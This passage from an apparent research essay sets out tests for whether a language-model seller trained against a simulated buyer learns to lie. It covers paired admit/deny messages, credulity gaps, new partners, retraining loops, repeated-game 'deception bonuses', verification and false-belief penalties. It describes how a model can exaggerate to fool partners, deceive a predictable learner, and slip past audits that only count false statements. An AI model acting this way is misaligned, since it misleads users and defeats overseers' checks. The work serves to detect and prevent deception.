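The test runs a conversation about each of a few hundred flawed products until the buyer asks about flaws. It then continues each conversation twice, once with a scripted message that admits the flaw and once with one that denies it, keeping everything else the same. The gain from lying is the average reward after denying the flaw minus the average reward after admitting it, and this gain determines the lying rate under a drift penalty. The messages need to be scripted because a model that seldom lies would supply too few examples of lying.

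The next test keeps the message fixed and changes the product, so that the same denial is true in one conversation and false in the other. A buyer who acts the same way in both can't tell the true denial from the false one. A buyer who buys less when the denial is false must be checking it or picking up on some other clue.

If there are only a few messages, it is better to try all of them in every state. In the five-state reporting game, this means testing 25 combinations, and the results show directly which message earns the most in each state.

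In a sound setup, the gain from lying is zero or negative, or at least small compared with the drift penalty *β*. With *β* = 0.1, a gain of 0.04 multiplies the odds of lying by 1.5, and a gain of 0.60 multiplies them by about 400.

### Compare the buyer's trust with the seller's record

A buyer who acts on every claim isn't credulous if the claims are true. The second part therefore uses messages from the model in training to compare how strongly the buyer responds to claims with how well those claims predict the truth. For products the seller calls flawless, the credulity gap is the difference between the buyer's confidence in that claim and the share of those products that are flawless. It helps to ask the buyer for a probability, since a buyer who can only accept or refuse may act the same way at 60% confidence as at 95%.

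In a reporting game, the equivalent test compares the average action with the average state after each message, as in the earlier check on Cai and Wang's receivers. Checking only whether actions and states rise together isn't enough. If a sender always adds 1 and the receiver believes her, the action and the state both rise one for one with the message, but every action is 1 too high.

The gap can be close to zero at the start of training even if the buyer believes everything, because the model hasn't begun to lie. Developers should measure the gap again as training goes on.

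### Try partners the model has never met

The third part tests the trained model with new buyers. Most of the improvement should carry over if the model learned to sell better. If it learned to exploit one buyer, its sales should fall, just as *LOGIGEN*'s agent did worse with a different simulated customer. The untrained model should face the same new buyers, in case they are harder to sell to.

These invented results show what a sound setup and an unsound one might look like. In the sound setup, the buyer looks up most claims before deciding. In both setups, the model lied 1% of the time before training, and *β* is 0.1.

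| Invented data | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed products sold when the seller admits the flaw | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Flawed products sold when the seller denies it | 28 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Gain from lying | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Share of the trained seller's "flawless" products that are flawless | 99% | 55% |
| Buyer's average confidence in that claim | 95% | 95% |
| Credulity gap (percentage points) | −4 | 40 |
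| Flawed products the trained seller sells to its training buyer | 10% | 58% |
| Flawed products it sells to new buyers | 11% | 24% |

Both buyers are equally confident in what they hear, but only one has good reason to be. The 0.04 in the sound column could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.10. Even a gain of 0.10 would raise lying only from 1% to 2.7%. But without a drift penalty, any real gain would eventually matter, and the developer would need many more pairs to rule out such a gain.

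*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) is a useful template for testing with different partners. It puts 18 language models in the role of customer-service agents whose employer would rather not give customers what it owes them. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the company owes. The researchers score only the cases where it answers correctly, so they don't mistake ignorance for lying. They run the same cases with customers of low, medium and high trust, who differ in how readily they check what the agent tells them.

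Eleven of the models lied often enough for a comparison, and they lied in about 38% of cases however trusting the customers were. But the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones, so successful lies went from roughly 7% of cases to 22%. An audit that recorded only how often the models lied would miss this increase, so audits should also record how often lies succeed. The steady rate of lying isn't evidence against the best-response argument, because these models hadn't trained with these customers.

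New partners should differ from the old one in more than their prompts. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* points out that language models playing users tend to be predictable and cooperative. The best test uses people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The simulated customers created an "easy mode" in which the agent succeeded more often than with people. They volunteered complete information early and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers. The study didn't measure how often customers believed false claims, but customers who don't object to mistakes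 are probably not much more likely to object to lies.

### Why a fixed sceptic doesn't help

A training partner that discounts every claim by the same amount is as exploitable as one that believes every claim, so telling a credulous buyer to be suspicious may not help. If *b* is 1 and the partner subtracts 2 from every message, the sender learns to add 3, and the partner ends up 1 above the truth, just as a believer would. The incentive to lie also grows, because an honest report would now leave the action 3 below the sender's ideal, for a loss of 9 instead of 1. When the trained sender meets a real user who believes it, that user ends up 3 above the truth.

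In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) found a similar effect even when the sender and the receiver wanted the same action. Their sender was a simple learning algorithm that sometimes tried messages at random. The receiver responded cautiously because of this, and the algorithm learned to exaggerate to compensate.

A sender can fool a partner that inverts messages by telling the truth. In the D-Day game, a sender trained with a fixed inverter would announce Calais, attack Calais and win 1.4 every time. An auditor who counted false statements would find none, and the paired test would show that lying loses reward, which would seem reassuring. Trying every combination of message and action reveals the problem. In the second part of the test, a large gap in either direction is a warning.

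### Retrain the partner after each round

The developer can keep updating the discount instead of holding it constant. Suppose the sender trains until it reaches a best response, then the partner trains on the sender's messages paired with the true states, and they repeat this. A share α of partners stay naive throughout, perhaps because the developer keeps some old copies in use. Let *I*(*n*) be the amount the sender adds in round *n*.

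After round *n*, the retrained partners subtract *I*(*n*) and the naive ones subtract nothing, so the average discount is (1 − α)*I*(*n*). The sender's best message adds its bias to the average discount, which gives

*I*(*n* + 1) = *b* + (1 − α)*I*(*n*).

Everyone believes the sender in round 1, so *I*(1) = *b*. With *b* = 1 and α = 0.25:

| Round | Sender adds | Retrained partners subtract | Retrained partners' error | Naive partners' error |
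|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 1.75 | 0.56 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 0.42 | 2.73 |
| Limit | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Inflation stops growing when *I* = *b* + (1 − α)*I*, so *I* = *b*/α. The sender in Ottaviani and Squintani's model and in Kartik and colleagues' model inflates by the same amount when some receivers are naive and the rest know her strategy. Retraining reaches this amount step by step, without either side having to calculate it.

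At the end, the retrained partners recover the true state. Only the naive quarter are still deceived, but their error is four times as large as at the start, and the average squared error over all partners rises from 1 to 4. A developer who monitored only the newest partner would see its error shrink to zero and might conclude that the problem was solved.

If α is 0, the formula becomes *I*(*n*) = *nb*. Each round of training then raises the sender by one level, and on an unlimited scale inflation grows without limit. The sender always ends its turn with the partner's estimate 1 above the truth, and the partner then learns to correct for the inflation. After ten rounds the sender adds 10, so a real user who takes its messages literally ends up 10 above the truth. On the five-point scale, the sender stops at L3, where it reveals only whether the state is 1.

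Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted a receiver to their language models' messages, which amounts to one round of retraining. The formula predicts that if they had then trained the models for reward against this receiver, the models would have learned to add 2*b*.

The calculation assumes that each side trains fully before the other moves. Calvano and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, a receiver that always knows the sender's current strategy and responds to it immediately. They proved that the sender's strategy never settles once the bias is more than half the distance between neighboring states. In their simulations with 21 states, senders in the highest states shared a message, while those in lower states kept adopting messages used in the states above them. When a message used in the lowest states was abandoned, senders in the middle states took it over, and the cycle continued.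 Because the receiver kept up with the changes, both players did better than in the best equilibrium of the standard game.

This is encouraging, but few developers could give a partner perfect knowledge of a language model that is still changing. Calvano and colleagues suspect that if the receiver lagged behind, messages would become more extreme and communication might collapse into babbling. The partner in the table lags behind, and the messages do become more extreme.

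### Let both sides learn together

Developers could also train the sender and its partner at the same time. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated this with two simple learning algorithms in a reporting game with six states between 0 and 1. They ran the simulation 1,000 times at each level of bias.

The two algorithms nearly always ended up close to an equilibrium, and the sender revealed less as the bias increased. With a bias between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next best. Above 0.3, they ended up at the only equilibrium, babbling, in which messages communicate nothing. Training both sides therefore removed most systematic deception, but it didn't make the sender honest.

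The one exception was when low states were more likely than high ones. The receiver then did worse than if it had ignored every message, and the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect this happened because the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions. So a training partner isn't necessarily safe just because it is learning too.

It isn't clear why these algorithms settled down when Calvano and colleagues' sender didn't. The receivers learned in different ways, and Condorelli and Furlan's could choose from only 11 actions. Their messages had no meaning before training, so the receiver couldn't take them literally. Real users can, so a sender that has learned to babble with its training partner may still mislead them. Calvano and colleagues report that when some receivers took messages literally, their simulations showed the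 same general patterns but the sender adopted the literal meanings.

### What a predictable learner gives away

A player can exploit the way a partner learns. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents who respond only to how often a player has chosen each action. It defines the deception bonus as how much more the player gets from the best sequence of actions than from the best fixed strategy they could announce in advance. The announced strategy can be random, so unpredictability alone doesn't count as deception.

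In one of their games, a player chooses A or B and an opponent tries to guess which. The player loses 1 if the guess is correct and earns 1 if it is wrong. The opponent can also pass, which gives the player nothing and the opponent a tiny reward. If the player announces that she will choose at random, the opponent passes every time and she earns 0.

Now suppose that the opponent guesses whatever she has chosen more often, passes when the counts are equal, and starts by guessing A. She plays B, A, B, A and so on:

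- In round 1 the opponent guesses A, so she wins 1 by playing B.
- In round 2 the record shows one B, so the opponent guesses B and she wins 1 with A.
- In round 3 the counts are equal, so the opponent passes. She plays B anyway to restore the lead that will mislead it next time.
- In round 4 the opponent guesses B again, and she wins 1 with A.

After that she wins every second round and never loses. Over 100 rounds she earns 51, all of it from the deception bonus. She does this without sending any messages, because the opponent treats her past choices as a guide to her next one.

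The size of the bonus depends on the game. It is zero if the opponent has one action that is best whatever the player does, and in other games it can be arbitrarily large. Ahmadi and colleagues generated random games and found that the bonus was much larger on average in zero-sum games than in games where the players' interests could overlap. In both kinds, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

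They also proved that finding even an approximately best sequence can be computationally intractable, which offers some protection in complicated games. But a sender can profit without the best sequence, as the alternating player shows.

The bonus matters most when the partner learns during a conversation, or when the sender's reward covers several of the partner's updates. The sender could then gain by being honest until the partner trusts it. If the reward covers only the current exchange, training doesn't reward the sender for building trust. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by limiting the reward in this way or by using a learning rule that allows no bonus. Ahmadi and colleagues cite work that identifies such rules.

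### Let the partner check claims

Verification reduces the gain from lying without requiring the partner to guess how much the sender exaggerates. Suppose that a successful lie earns the seller 1, and that the buyer checks a share *q* of claims. An exposed lie loses the sale and costs the seller a fine *F*. The average gain from lying is

(1 − *q*) − *qF*,

which is negative when *q* is above 1/(1 + *F*). With no fine, the buyer has to check everything to remove the gain completely. A fine of 1 lowers the threshold to 50% and a fine of 4 lowers it to 20%. The seller must not be able to predict which claims the buyer will check, or training will move the lies to the others.

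This remedy needs reliable evidence and a budget for checking. To use the budget better, Mahmud and colleagues told Grok, the receiver that spent too much on checks, how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim. In their larger game, this cut Grok's checking costs by about 19% without making its judgments less accurate.

Checks also miss what the sender leaves out. When Mahmud and colleagues let the receiver see the truth about every feature the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing facts and the receiver's estimates improved, but the sender began to mention only the favorable features. A partner therefore has to treat silence as evidence. If every seller with a flawless product says so, a seller who says nothing probably has a flawed one. A buyer who still thinks the chances are even is being credulous.

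### Penalize false beliefs

The developer can also add a penalty to the reward for misleading the partner, which greatly reduced deception in Abdulhai and colleagues' housing experiment. The developer has to know the facts and estimate what the partner believes, and the penalty won't cover any false belief left out of that estimate.

How well the penalty works also depends on the partner. In the reporting game, suppose the reward subtracts *w* times the square of the partner's error. This changes the sender's payoff as guilt did earlier, so the best lie to a partner that believes every message is again *b*/(1 + *w*), which shrinks as *w* grows but never reaches zero. With *b* = 1 and *w* = 9, inflation falls from 1 to 0.1.

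If the partner subtracts *c* from every message, the sender's best lie becomes *c* + *b*/(1 + *w*). With *c* = 1, the sender learns to add 1.1 to the true value. The partner subtracts 1 and is off by only 0.1, so the penalty is small and the training looks successful. But a real user who takes the same message literally is off by 1.1.

A credulous training partner is useful when the reward penalizes false beliefs, because every lie it believes adds to the penalty. If the partner is sceptical, the lies it disbelieves go unpenalized. Developers who use such a reward should therefore keep a credulous partner during training, or estimate what a credulous user would have concluded from each message, and use sceptical partners to test the model afterwards.
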